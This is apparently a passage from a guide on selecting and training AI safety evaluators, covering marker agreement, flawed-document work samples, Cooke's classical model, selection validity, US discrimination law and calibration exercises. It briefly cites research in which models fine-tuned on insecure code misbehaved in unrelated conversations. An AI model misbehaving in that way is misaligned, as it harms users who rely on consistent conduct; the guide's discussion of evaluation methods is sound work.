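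Much of the disagreement was systematic. The psychiatrists' average ratings differed by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, one put safety first, one cared most about keeping the person engaged, and one emphasised the person's culture. Jafari and colleagues conclude that better measurement would not remove such differences. Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common each outlook is, but a candidate's mark in a test like this could depend on who marked it.

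Markers agree more when they look for something specific. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) reports a test in which assessors rated evidence about security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same rating 60% of the time and were within one level of each other 96.7% of the time, though two people choosing ratings at random would be within one level 62.5% of the time. The assessors tended to disagree when a developer's documents described a control but no file showed that it was in place. Evaluators face the same problem when a company describes a safeguard without providing evidence that it works, so a marking guide should specify how much credit a description deserves.

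High agreement can also mislead. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), expert scientists judged whether comments that human peer reviewers had made on research papers were correct. Pairs of scientists agreed on 84.7% of 568 comments. But Cohen's kappa, a measure that allows for agreement by chance, was only 0.12:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

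These figures imply a chance agreement of about 83%, presumably because the scientists judged nearly all the comments to be correct. Two people who each marked 90% of comments "correct" at random would agree 82% of the time. The scientists agreed less about how significant a comment was than about whether it was correct. Markers of a work sample should therefore give one score for whether a candidate found a flaw and another for how well the candidate judged its importance.

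### Building the pack

The employer starts by collecting studies with known results and removing the results. For example, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that, in a laboratory trial, language models did not raise the share of novices who completed all three core tasks. Among those who stayed for the whole study, 79.7% of the group with language models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5% of the others. Candidates could read the design and then give a probability for each result. A candidate who expects AI to help with everything would get the result for the core tasks wrong.

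Test questions can also come from experiments on how training changes a model's behaviour. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* describes earlier work in which researchers trained models on narrowly harmful data, such as insecure code, and found that the models then misbehaved in unrelated conversations. Experts the researchers surveyed before publication found the result highly unexpected. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) reports that leading language models were also not naturally good at predicting misalignment from training data, although a method that broke the problem into parts did better than chance.

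Candidates who follow AI closely may remember the results of famous studies. *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* used papers old enough that the medical residents would not have read them. This is harder in AI safety, because old studies are about obsolete models. An employer could use unpublished results, with permission, or less famous studies with the names removed. It could also ask candidates after the test which studies they recognised. A commenter on *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* describes a similar check for AI models, where the model is given only a paper's title and authors and asked what it can recall.

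The pack also needs documents with planted flaws, because outcomes can't show whether someone can judge an argument separately from its conclusion. Four flaws are especially relevant to AI safety.

| Flaw | Example document | What a good answer explains |
|---|---|---|
| Small sample | Three of five people with AI complete a task, compared with one of five without it. The report concludes that AI helps. | If AI made no difference and four of the ten people were going to succeed, at least three would be in the AI group about a quarter of the time. |
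| Contaminated test data | A model scores 90% on questions that were online before its training ended. | The model may have seen the answers, so the score may overstate its ability. |
| Weak effort to draw out a capability | A model fails a hacking task after one attempt, with a basic prompt and no tools. The report concludes that it lacks the skill. | Someone who tried harder might succeed, so the failure is weak evidence of safety. |
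| Conclusion wider than the test | Novices with AI do much better on written biology questions. The report concludes that AI would help them in a laboratory. | Written answers don't show whether people can do the practical work. |

Employers can adapt work samples from real research. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists earlier studies of whether AI helps people with dangerous science. One is a laboratory pilot with five people in each group. Its results leaned towards AI, unlike the main result of the later trial. Another study found that AI made novices 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks, but it involved no laboratory work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports that its sample was too small for statistically significant results. An employer could delete a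 statement like this and see who notices the problem.

Finding planted flaws is hard even for experienced people. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* reports that a medical journal asked 607 of its reviewers to assess papers to which researchers had added nine major errors, and the reviewers found 2.6 on average. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that the average ranged from 2.58 to 3.0 across the three papers. An employer who expects good candidates to find every flaw will reject nearly all of them. Putting one main flaw in each document makes marking easier, because every candidate has the same number of chances to find something.

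Some documents should have no serious flaw. Otherwise a candidate who distrusted everything would get full marks. A sound document should be about as long as the others and include some harmless imperfections, such as a missing software version, so that candidates have to decide which problems matter.

For each document, candidates give the probability that the evidence supports the conclusion as worded, and write a short explanation under supervision. Two people mark every explanation, using a guide the employer wrote before testing began. The markers shouldn't see candidates' names or each other's marks. They also shouldn't see whether candidates predicted the hidden results correctly, because a lucky forecast could make weak reasoning look better.

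### Seed questions and Cooke's classical model

A seed question is a question from an expert's own field whose answer the examiner knows and the expert does not. The risk analyst Roger Cooke used such questions to decide how much weight to give each expert on a panel. His method, developed in the 1980s and now called the classical model, could help an employer compare candidates or combine the judgements of evaluators it already employs.

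Each expert answers every seed question with three numbers, the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, as in the Forecasting Proficiency Test. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true values will fall below the lowest number, 45% between the lowest and middle, 45% between the middle and highest, and 5% above the highest.

The calibration score compares these shares, p, with the shares the expert actually got, s:

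D = s₁ × ln(s₁ ÷ p₁) + … + s₄ × ln(s₄ ÷ p₄)

D is zero for a perfect match and grows as the shares move apart. If no true values fall in an interval, its term counts as zero. The examiner multiplies D by twice the number of questions and uses a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom to find the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. This probability is the calibration score, and higher is better.

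The information score rewards narrow ranges. For each question, the examiner sets a range wide enough to contain everyone's answers, and r is the share of that range in each of the expert's four intervals:

Information = p₁ × ln(p₁ ÷ r₁) + … + p₄ × ln(p₄ ÷ r₄)

The expert's score is the average across questions. Suppose a question asks for a percentage and the range is 0 to 100. Someone who answers 5, 50 and 95 gets an information score of zero, while someone who answers 20, 30 and 50 gets about 0.86.

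*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) explains that an expert's weight depends on both scores, and that the examiner can set a minimum calibration score below which an expert gets no weight. In the usual version, the examiner multiplies the two scores and scales the results so the weights add up to 1. The table shows three invented candidates who answered ten seed questions, with the minimum calibration score set at 0.05.

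| Candidate | True values in each interval | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.8 | 0.66 | 57% |
| Tomasz | 2, 3, 4, 1 | 0.31 | 1.6 | 0.50 | 43% |
| Wen | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.5 | 0.005 | 0% |

Wen gave the narrowest ranges, but six of the ten true values fell outside them, so he gets no weight. Calibration scores can differ by a factor of hundreds, while information scores rarely differ by more than a factor of a few, so an expert can't make up for bad calibration by giving narrow ranges. Tomasz was overconfident too, with three values outside his ranges when one would be expected, but his ranges were narrower than Ruth's, so he still gets almost as much weight as she does.

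Cooke and Louis Goossens tested the method on data from 45 expert panels, comparing it with equal weights and with the best expert alone. Performance weights generally did better than equal weights. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) identifies two problems with the comparison. Cooke and Goossens judged the combined forecasts by calibration times information, the same quantity that sets the weights. They also scored the forecasts on the seed questions used to set the weights, so the results don't show how well the weights would work on new questions.

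*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) used a simulation to test weights on 40 new questions. Forecasts with performance weights had errors 13% to 19% smaller than those with equal weights, according to a proper scoring rule. Cooke's method also has an optimised version, which chooses the minimum calibration score that makes the combined forecast look best on the seed questions. This version gave almost all the weight to one or two experts and did little or no better than equal weights on the new questions. Employers who use the method should probably avoid the optimised version.

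Related seed questions are also a problem, as they are in a track record, because one mistaken assumption can look like several independent mistakes. When the simulated seed questions were moderately related, the usual method scored 25.5% of well-calibrated generalists below 0.05, compared with an expected 5% or so. A corrected method reduced this to about 9%. Seed questions for evaluators should therefore cover different developers, types of test and kinds of harm.

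A study of AI models suggests that giving evaluators different weights matters less after an employer has removed the weak candidates, though human panels may differ. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) used Cooke's method to combine answers from several models. Simple averaging was competitive when all the models were strong, and Cooke's weights were more useful when some were unreliable.

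The method assumes that skill on seed questions extends to the questions that matter. Cooke and Goossens found some support for this at a technical institution, where teachers did better than students on technical questions on both scores. But those questions had known answers, unlike many that evaluators face, and the weights can't correct a mistake that the whole panel shares.

### One candidate's pack

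Suppose Tomasz, who got a calibration score of 0.31 on the seed questions, now takes the rest of the test. The first eight questions use real studies and events with their actual results, but Tomasz's probabilities are invented.

| Question | Tomasz | Result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do more novices with language models than without complete the core laboratory tasks? | 60% | No | 0.72 |
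| Among novices who stay to the end, do more of those with language models succeed at growing cells? | 70% | Yes | 0.18 |
| Do METR's programmers finish tasks faster with AI in the first trial? | 70% | No | 0.98 |
| Do they believe afterwards that AI made them faster? | 80% | Yes | 0.08 |
| Does training on insecure code make a model misbehave in unrelated conversations? | 30% | Yes | 0.98 |
| Does the best Cybench score pass 62% in 2025? | 60% | Yes | 0.32 |
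| Does the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, pass 88% in 2025? | 40% | No | 0.32 |
| Does OpenAI raise its biological and chemical risk rating to high in 2025? | 50% | Yes | 0.50 |

His average is 0.51, slightly worse than answering 50% throughout. That doesn't make him a bad candidate, because several of these results surprised most experts. If the other candidates averaged 0.60 on the same questions, with a standard deviation of 0.15, he would be 0.6 standard deviations better than their average.

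Eight forecasts are too few for a firm conclusion either way. Applying the Spearman-Brown formula to the tournament results gives a reliability of about 0.26 to 0.53 for a record this short. The true figure is probably lower, because two of the questions come from the same laboratory trial and two from the same METR trial.

Tomasz then reads six documents, four with a planted flaw and two without. Each marker records whether he identified each flaw and explained how it affects the conclusion, and whether he treated a harmless imperfection in a sound document as a serious flaw.

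| Document | Probability that the evidence supports the conclusion | Marker 1 | Marker 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small sample | 35% | Yes | Yes |
| Contaminated test data | 20% | Yes | Yes |
| Weak effort to draw out a capability | 75% | No | No |
| Conclusion wider than the test | 15% | Yes | No |
| Sound | 80% | Yes | Yes |
| Sound | 55% | No | No |

Tomasz's probabilities have an average Brier score of 0.33 when a sound document counts as true and a flawed one as false. A candidate who gave every document 20% would score 0.48 without reading any of them. Most of Tomasz's error comes from the third document, where he accepted a model's single failed attempt as good evidence that it lacked a dangerous skill. An employer would want to ask him about this in an interview, since evaluators who make this mistake could call a dangerous model safe.

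One marker gave the candidate four points out of six and the other gave him three. They disagreed about the fourth document, where he wrote that the conclusion "goes too far" without saying what the test had failed to measure. The marking guide should have settled whether this was enough. A third marker can decide his final mark, but the employer should keep the original marks to measure how well the markers agree.

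One candidate's six documents are too few to measure agreement, so the employer pools the marks for all 20 candidates, for a total of 120 answers. Suppose both markers say yes to 50 answers and no to 46, Marker 1 alone says yes to 13, and Marker 2 alone says yes to 11. They agree on 96 of 120 answers, or 80%. Marker 1 says yes 52.5% of the time and Marker 2 says yes 50.8% of the time, so they would agree on about 50% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.60, which means their agreement is 60% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

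If the documents had been much easier, both markers might have said yes to 94 answers and no to two, with 12 disagreements in each direction. They would still agree 80% of the time, but chance agreement would be about 79% and kappa only 0.03. Almost all the candidates would have similar marks, and most of the remaining differences would come from the markers. Trying the documents on a few existing staff first would show which flaws are too easy or too hard to be useful.

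## From scores to a hiring decision

After testing, an employer may have a questionnaire score, reasoning test results, work sample marks and interview notes for each candidate, and these will often conflict. To choose whom to hire, the employer has to define good work, choose the measures, decide how much each one counts, select candidates and later check whether those selections were right. The first three steps should happen before anyone sees a score, because a panel that sets its standards afterwards can justify almost any candidate.

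### Setting the criterion

The criterion is the outcome a test should predict, and in most hiring research it is a supervisor's rating of overall performance. The choice of criterion can change which tests look useful. *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* reports US Army data in which ability tests correlated at 0.65 with soldiers' measured proficiency but at only 0.15 with ratings by supervisors and peers. By contrast, more conscientious people get slightly better ratings in ordinary jobs but were slightly less accurate among Good Judgment forecasters.

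*Revisiting predictor criterion construct congruence* argues that a test predicts job performance better when the test and the performance measure cover the same content. An employer could define good evaluation work as correctly judging whether evidence supports a claim as worded, and giving probabilities that prove well calibrated when they can be checked. The definition should also state how much worse it is to miss a flaw in a safety report than to question a sound one.

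### What a better measure is worth

Suppose 200 people apply for 10 posts, and the employer takes the ten with the highest scores on one measure. Their average advantage over all the applicants is

Advantage in work quality = validity × average test score of those chosen

with both the advantage and the scores in standard deviations from the applicants' average. If the scores are bell-shaped, the top 5% average 2.06. The table uses correlations from the Good Judgment Project, and its last column counts how many of the ten hires would belong to the best fifth of applicants.

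| Basis of the choice | Validity | Average advantage of the hires | Hires from the best fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing names at random | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Actively open-minded thinking (AOT) questionnaire | 0.10 | 0.21 | 2.6 |
| Combined reasoning tests | 0.27 | 0.56 | 3.8 |
| Proxy score over many forecasts | 0.60 | 1.24 | 6.8 |

The average hire is at the 58th percentile of applicants with an advantage of 0.21, and at the 89th with an advantage of 1.24. Even with the best of these measures, about three of the ten hires would be outside the best fifth of applicants.

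These figures assume that scores predict an evaluator's work as well as they predict political forecasts, which nobody has shown. They also assume that work quality follows a bell curve and rises linearly with the score, and that everyone accepts the job. If half of those offered a job decline, regardless of score, the ten hires will come from the top 20 applicants, who average 1.75, and the advantage at a validity of 0.60 falls from 1.24 to 1.05.

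Range restriction reduces the figures further. If researchers measured a test's validity in a broad group and the applicants' scores are less spread out, then

Validity among applicants = r × u ÷ √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

where r is the validity in the broad group and u is the applicants' standard deviation divided by the broad group's. If u is 0.6, a validity of 0.60 falls to 0.41 and the advantage falls from 1.24 to 0.85. A validity of 0.27 becomes 0.17, and 0.10 becomes 0.06, with advantages of 0.34 and 0.12.

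The size of this loss depends on who was tested. It should be small for figures from the Good Judgment Project's select forecasters. But the 17-minute set of reasoning tasks was piloted on members of the public, and its validity of 0.61 would probably drop a good deal among people with graduate degrees in machine learning.

### What personnel research says

Employers have tested job candidates for about a century. The most cited summary of the research, by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter in 1998, put ability tests among the best predictors of job performance, with a correlation of 0.51. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2021), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued that this figure and many others were too high because researchers had corrected too much for range restriction.

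Researchers estimated the size of the correction mostly from studies in which employers had used the test itself to hire people. But about 80% of the studies they corrected had tested people already in the job, who had usually been hired some other way. Those people's scores were nearly as spread out as applicants' scores would have been, so these studies needed little correction.

The table comes from *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Validity should be above the figure in the fourth column in about nine settings in ten. The last column gives White Americans' average score minus Black Americans' average score, in standard deviations.

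| Measure | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Validity in a poor setting | Black–White difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Job-knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| Ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.79 |
| Conscientiousness questionnaire | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.02 | −0.07 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.32 |
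| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 | 0.49 |

In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same questions and interviewers score the answers against a guide. An unstructured interview is an ordinary conversation, and it predicts job performance less than half as well. The measures most like the job predict best, so an employer should expect more from a test written for evaluators than from a general one.

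Validity varies widely between settings. Huffcutt and Murphy emphasize this for interviews in *Structured interviews*, and Sackett and colleagues suggest reading the interview's validity as "0.42, plus or minus 0.24". A cautious employer might therefore put more trust in a job-knowledge test, which has a slightly lower average validity but a better worst case. However, *What Do We Know About Job Knowledge Tests?* (2025) notes that the figure for these tests had rested mainly on a very brief analysis from more than 30 years earlier.

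Other researchers dispute the revised ranking. Ones and Viswesvaran, in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, defend correcting the figures from studies of existing staff. Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, point out that the new list mixes corrected and uncorrected figures, so some of the differences between measures may come from the corrections. They also object to ranking abilities alongside methods such as interviews, which can themselves measure ability. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025), in *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation*, reply that most of these objections are unrelated to their rule of leaving a figure uncorrected when there is no sound basis for correcting it.

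*A reply to commentaries on “Revisiting the design of selection systems”* makes a fairly strong case on range restriction. It cites an older review, which found that ability tests correlated with performance at 0.34 among existing staff, 0.30 among applicants whose employers had not used the test to choose them, and 0.26 where employers had used it. This pattern is expected if choosing people by a test weakens its correlation with their later performance.

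Newer estimates for ability tests are lower still. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) puts their validity at 0.22 in studies from this century. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates and General Mental Ability*, found a steep fall over four waves of data. They attribute it to employers increasingly requiring degrees, which has made applicants for a given job more alike in ability.

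A short reasoning test is still worth giving to applicants for evaluator posts, although most of them have degrees, which suggests that ability tests will have low validity here too. Reasoning tests correlated at up to 0.27 with accuracy among Good Judgment forecasters, who were also highly educated, compared with 0.16 for job ratings in recent studies. Both figures are uncorrected. Reasoning ability therefore seems to matter somewhat more for judging probabilities than for getting good ratings from a supervisor.

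### Setting the weights

An employer can expect more from a combination of measures than from any one of them. With equal weights, the validity of a combination of n measures is

Combined validity = sum of the validities ÷ √(n + n × (n − 1) × c)

where c is the average correlation between the measures. Suppose an employer uses a structured interview, a job-knowledge test and a work sample, with the revised validities of 0.42, 0.40 and 0.33, and the scores correlate at 0.25 with one another. The combined validity is 1.15 ÷ √4.5, or 0.54. The ten hires would then average about 1.1 standard deviations above the applicants.

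With a validity of 0.10, the AOT questionnaire would make the combination worse if it were added as a fourth measure with equal weight. The combination's validity would fall to 0.47 if the questionnaire overlapped with the other measures as much as they do with each other, and to 0.53 if it didn't overlap with them at all. With no overlap, the ideal weight for the questionnaire would be small and would raise the validity by only about 0.01 over the other three measures alone. With the higher overlap, the employer would do best to ignore the questionnaire.

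Sackett and colleagues found the same thing with a conscientiousness questionnaire. In their best-weighted combination of six measures, conscientiousness got a weight of −0.04 and structured interviews got 0.39. They did not include a questionnaire on AOT or need for cognition. The nearest evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, where AOT added nothing significant to reasoning ability and political knowledge. An employer who has measured reasoning and knowledge directly can leave out the AOT or need for cognition questionnaire, or use it only to suggest interview questions.

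Choosing weights in advance matters more than finding the perfect ones. In the three-measure example, the best possible weights would raise validity only from 0.54 to 0.55. But weights chosen after the scores are known can decide who gets the job. Suppose Ruth and Tomasz are competing for the last post, with these scores in standard deviations above the average applicant.

| | Work sample | Knowledge test | Interview | Average, equal weights | Average, work sample counted twice |
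|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1.8 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.07 | 1.25 |
| Tomasz | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.10 | 0.98 |

Either set of weights is reasonable, so a panel that already preferred one candidate could justify using the set that favoured that candidate. Writing the weights down before testing prevents this. The employer should also decide in advance whether any measure needs a minimum score, since a good interview probably can't make up for knowing nothing about how developers test AI models.

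Marking work samples and holding interviews for 200 applicants would take two people enormous effort. The employer could give everyone the knowledge test, which a computer can mark, and invite the best 40 to do the rest. By a rough calculation, the ten hires would still average 1.08 standard deviations above the average applicant, compared with 1.12 if everyone had completed every stage. The first test rarely eliminates people who would have been among the best overall.

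### Telling close candidates apart

Each score contains some error, and the standard error of measurement estimates how much:

Standard error = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

The AOT scale had a reliability of 0.65 in the Good Judgment Project. If applicants' scores have a standard deviation of 0.6 on the 7-point scale, the standard error of one score is 0.6 × √0.35, or 0.35 points. The gap between two applicants' scores contains error from both, so its standard error is 0.35 × √2, or 0.50. An employer can be reasonably sure that a gap reflects a real difference in the trait only if it is about twice that size, roughly one point.

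A one-point gap in average score on a seven-item scale is equivalent to answering one point higher on every item. Only about a quarter of random pairs of applicants would differ by that much. With 200 applicants for ten posts, the tenth and eleventh would usually be tied or separated by a single answer, yet only one of them would be hired. Even a trustworthy gap predicts little, since with a validity of 0.10, a one-point gap corresponds to an expected difference in work quality of 0.17 standard deviations.

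More reliable measures reduce this problem but don't remove it, so the choice of the last few hires will often be close to random. An employer can set a margin in advance, treat candidates within it as equal, and choose between them on something the scores don't cover, such as a skill the rest of the team lacks. Assuming a validity of 0.54, filling the last two posts from the applicants ranked 11th to 20th instead of with the 9th and 10th would make those two hires only about 0.12 standard deviations worse on average.

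### How selection goes wrong

Faking does the most harm when an employer hires only the highest scorers. Suppose 20 of the 200 applicants guess which answers the employer wants and each raises their AOT score by one point. If they are otherwise like everyone else, they will take about seven of the ten places. Published validities are little guide to this problem, because most studies tested people who already had the job and so had nothing to gain by faking. Signs of faking include applicants' scores bunching near the top of the scale, well above those of the employer's own staff, and very high scorers handling evidence against their views badly in the work sample.

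Familiar questions cause a similar problem on reasoning tests. The three original questions of the Cognitive Reflection Test have appeared in newspapers and popular books, and a candidate who has seen the answers no longer has to resist the tempting wrong one. An employer can mix published questions with new ones of the same kind, such as the question about the rumour in a school. A candidate who gets the published ones right and the new ones wrong probably remembered the answers.

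People who apply to several AI safety organisations may take the same tests repeatedly, and their scores can rise without any change in ability. Counting only the better of two attempts also raises scores through luck. On a matrix test with a reliability of 0.71, this would add about 0.3 standard deviations on average, even if the candidate learned nothing from the first attempt. Everyone should therefore get the same number of attempts, and the employer should average them. Improvement on a knowledge test or a work sample is less of a concern, because someone who studies for these is learning part of the job.

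AI assistance is the biggest threat to tests that candidates take at home. Language models can answer almost every kind of item on these tests, and can write a convincing critique of a flawed report. Retesting the finalists under supervision can help detect cheating, but honest finalists will also score lower on average, because their high first scores were partly luck. On a test with a reliability of 0.71, ten honest people who averaged 2.06 standard deviations above the mean at home would average about 1.46 under supervision. One honest person with a first score of 2.06 could plausibly get anything from 0.1 to 2.8. One person's drop is therefore poor evidence of cheating, but an average drop much larger than expected across all the finalists suggests that many had help. It is simpler to use home tests only to decide who reaches the next stage, and to count only supervised results after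 that.

A good selection process can also produce a team that thinks alike. Proxy scores reward agreement with a group, and interviewers may prefer people who reason as they do. When a team averages its judgements, individual mistakes cancel out only if they are different mistakes:

Equivalent number of independent people = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × c)

Here n is the size of the team and c is the correlation between its members' errors. Ten evaluators whose errors correlate at 0.1 are equivalent to about five independent ones, and at 0.5 to fewer than two. An employer can check for correlated errors by having staff write down their forecasts before they discuss them. If the forecasts are similar and miss in the same direction, the team has a shared bias. The economists and machine-learning experts who predicted the result of the METR trial missed in the same direction, and the two groups' average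 errors were almost identical.

The last mistake is treating a trait score as a measure of expertise. A curious, open-minded person who forecasts elections well may not know that a model can fail a test because the tester did too little to draw out its abilities. This gap leads to sensible but general work, with good questions about sample size and none about how the model was prompted. Credentials predict little and are no better a measure of expertise, so employers should test candidates' knowledge directly.

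### Group differences and US law

The tests that measure reasoning most directly also have the largest average score gap between Black and White Americans, at 0.79 standard deviations for ability tests. An average gap doesn't show how any individual will score, but a high cut-off makes the two groups' chances of being hired very different. The table assumes that scores are bell-shaped with the same spread in both groups, and that 5% of White applicants pass the cut-off.

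| Measure used alone | Black applicants who pass | Ratio of the two pass rates |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 3.0% | 0.61 |
| Job-knowledge test | 1.4% | 0.29 |
| Work sample | 1.0% | 0.21 |
| Ability test | 0.7% | 0.15 |

These gaps come from general studies and could be smaller or larger among applicants for evaluator posts. They matter under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans employment discrimination. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high school diploma or a pass on a general intelligence test. Neither was significantly related to job performance, and both excluded more Black applicants. The company lost even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate.

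Courts now approach such "disparate impact" claims in three steps. The person suing has to show that a particular hiring practice causes the disparity. The employer then has to show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective practice with less disparate impact.

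Federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978 to explain how employers could meet this duty. Under the guidelines' four-fifths rule, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate is generally evidence of adverse impact. All four measures in the table would fail the rule at this cut-off. The rule is also erratic when few people are hired. If 120 applicants are White and 80 are Black, hiring six White and four Black applicants gives both groups a rate of 5%. Changing one appointment, so that seven White and three Black applicants are hired, lowers the ratio to 0.64 and fails the rule.

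In 2026 the federal government began to withdraw the guidelines. In June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that they are unconstitutional because they push employers towards decisions based on race. Under the opinion, aptitude tests are "presumptively job-related" and employers would be liable only for irrational or arbitrary practices. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, former leaders of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, reject this reading, arguing that it relies on an opinion that only one justice signed and ignores decades of Supreme Court decisions.

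On 16 October, the EEOC sent the White House a final rule withdrawing its guidance on testing for review (National Law Review, *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, 2026). The agency had planned to finish the rule in November and have it take effect in January 2027, but no final rule had appeared by early December. Federal agencies have already dropped the guidelines from their own hiring rules but must still use job-related procedures (NT Lakis, *OPM removes Uniform Guidelines references from federal hiring regulations*, 2026).

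Employers will still have a duty to show job-relatedness after the guidelines are gone, because it is in the statute. The EEOC has told its staff to stop work on charges that rest only on unintentional discrimination, but individuals can still sue, according to Legal 500's *EEOC Rescinds Long-Standing Guidance On Use Of Arrest And Conviction Records* (2026). States can also act under their own laws, and fourteen state attorneys general have affirmed that disparate impact remains enforceable. Illinois prohibits using AI in employment decisions where it has a discriminatory effect, which could affect an employer that scores written explanations with a language model.

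An employer can't safely fix a disparity after the results are in. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out a promotion exam for firefighters because White candidates had done better. The Supreme Court held that this was discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate impact case. Employers therefore have to consider group differences when they choose measures and weights. A work sample built from real safety evidence is easier to defend as job-related than a matrix test, although the score gap between groups can be nearly as large.

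Leaving out ability tests reduces validity less than researchers once believed. Sackett and colleagues calculated that dropping them from the combination of six measures lowers its validity from 0.61 to 0.56. With the older estimates, it would have fallen from 0.66 to 0.46.

### Checking the choices later

Large employers check a test by comparing hires' scores with their later performance. An organisation that hires ten evaluators can't learn much this way, partly because the hires all scored near the top and their scores vary little. If a test's scores correlate at 0.60 with performance among applicants, the expected correlation among the hires is only about 0.27. With ten people, a correlation of 0.27 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.43 to 0.77. The employer would need about 105 hires to have an 80% chance of detecting that correlation.

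Published averages should therefore outweigh a small local study. Suppose the employer finds no correlation between interview scores and performance among its ten hires. Sackett and colleagues estimate this correlation at 0.42 for structured interviews, with a standard deviation of 0.19 between settings. Weighting the two sources by their precision lowers the estimate only to about 0.34.

The employer would do better to give the tests to existing staff before using them on applicants, as most validity studies do, since staff who weren't selected with the tests will have more varied scores. Organisations that hire evaluators could also use the same work sample and pool their results. Five organisations with 20 evaluators each would have almost enough people to detect a correlation of 0.27. Supervisors shouldn't see the test scores before they rate anyone's work, because ratings influenced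 by the scores would make any test look valid.

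## Calibration training: practice with feedback

An employer can also try to improve the evaluators it has already hired. Calibration seems the easiest skill to train, because a trainer can compare people's stated probabilities with the results and show them the difference. Psychologists have tested this training since the 1950s. It usually makes overconfident people less confident, but there is much less evidence that it teaches them when to be confident.

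### The exercise

Trainees answer questions whose answers the trainer knows. For a true-or-false question, they give an answer and a confidence from 50% (a pure guess) to 100% (certain). For a question about a number, such as the year of Shakespeare's birth, they give a low and a high figure that they are 90% sure contain the answer. They then repeat the same cycle several times:

1. Answer a set of questions without looking anything up.
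2. Group the answers by stated confidence and count the right ones in each group.
3. Compare the share right with the stated confidence.
4. Decide what to change, and answer a new set.

The table shows how an invented trainee, Leila, did on 100 true-or-false questions. The last column gives the chance that a perfectly calibrated person would get as few right as she did.

| Stated confidence | Questions | Right | Share right | Chance of so few if calibrated |
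|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 75% |
| 60% | 15 | 9 | 60% | 60% |
| 70% | 15 | 9 | 60% | 28% |
| 80% | 20 | 13 | 65% | 9% |
| 90% | 20 | 14 | 70% | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 8 | 80% | 0% |

Leila's average confidence was 73.5%, but she got 64% right, so she was overconfident by 9.5 points. Most of the overconfidence is in the last three rows. When she says 90%, she should say something closer to 70%, and she should almost never say 100%.

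Training with intervals works the same way, except that the trainee keeps the confidence at 90% and changes the width. If only 12 of 20 intervals contain the answer, they are too narrow. Assuming roughly bell-shaped errors, they would have to be about twice as wide to contain it 90% of the time.

Commercial courses also teach techniques for estimating probabilities. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, describe two from a course sold by Hubbard Decision Research, a consultancy. One is the equivalent bet. For example, an evaluator might say she is 90% sure that a second team will reproduce a test result. She then imagines choosing between $1,000 if she is right and a wheel spin with a 90% chance of paying $1,000. If she prefers the wheel, she is less than 90% sure and should lower her figure. If she prefers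 to bet on her prediction, she should raise it. In the other technique, the premortem, trainees assume their answer is wrong, explain how that could have happened, and then revise it.

### Noise in small sets

A perfectly calibrated person who says 90% on 20 questions will get 16 or fewer right about 13% of the time. Someone who is right only 70% of the time when saying 90% will get 17 or more right about 11% of the time, and so appear well calibrated. At the 90% level, the standard error of the share right is about 7 percentage points with 20 answers and 3 with 100. Leila's score of 9 out of 15 at the 70% level is therefore no reason to change anything.

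Trainees on the Hubbard course learn that scoring below 14 on 20 interval questions probably means overconfidence, and that calibrated people typically score 17 to 19. A perfectly calibrated person almost never scores below 14, but someone whose 90% intervals contain the answer only 70% of the time still scores 14 or more in about six attempts out of ten.

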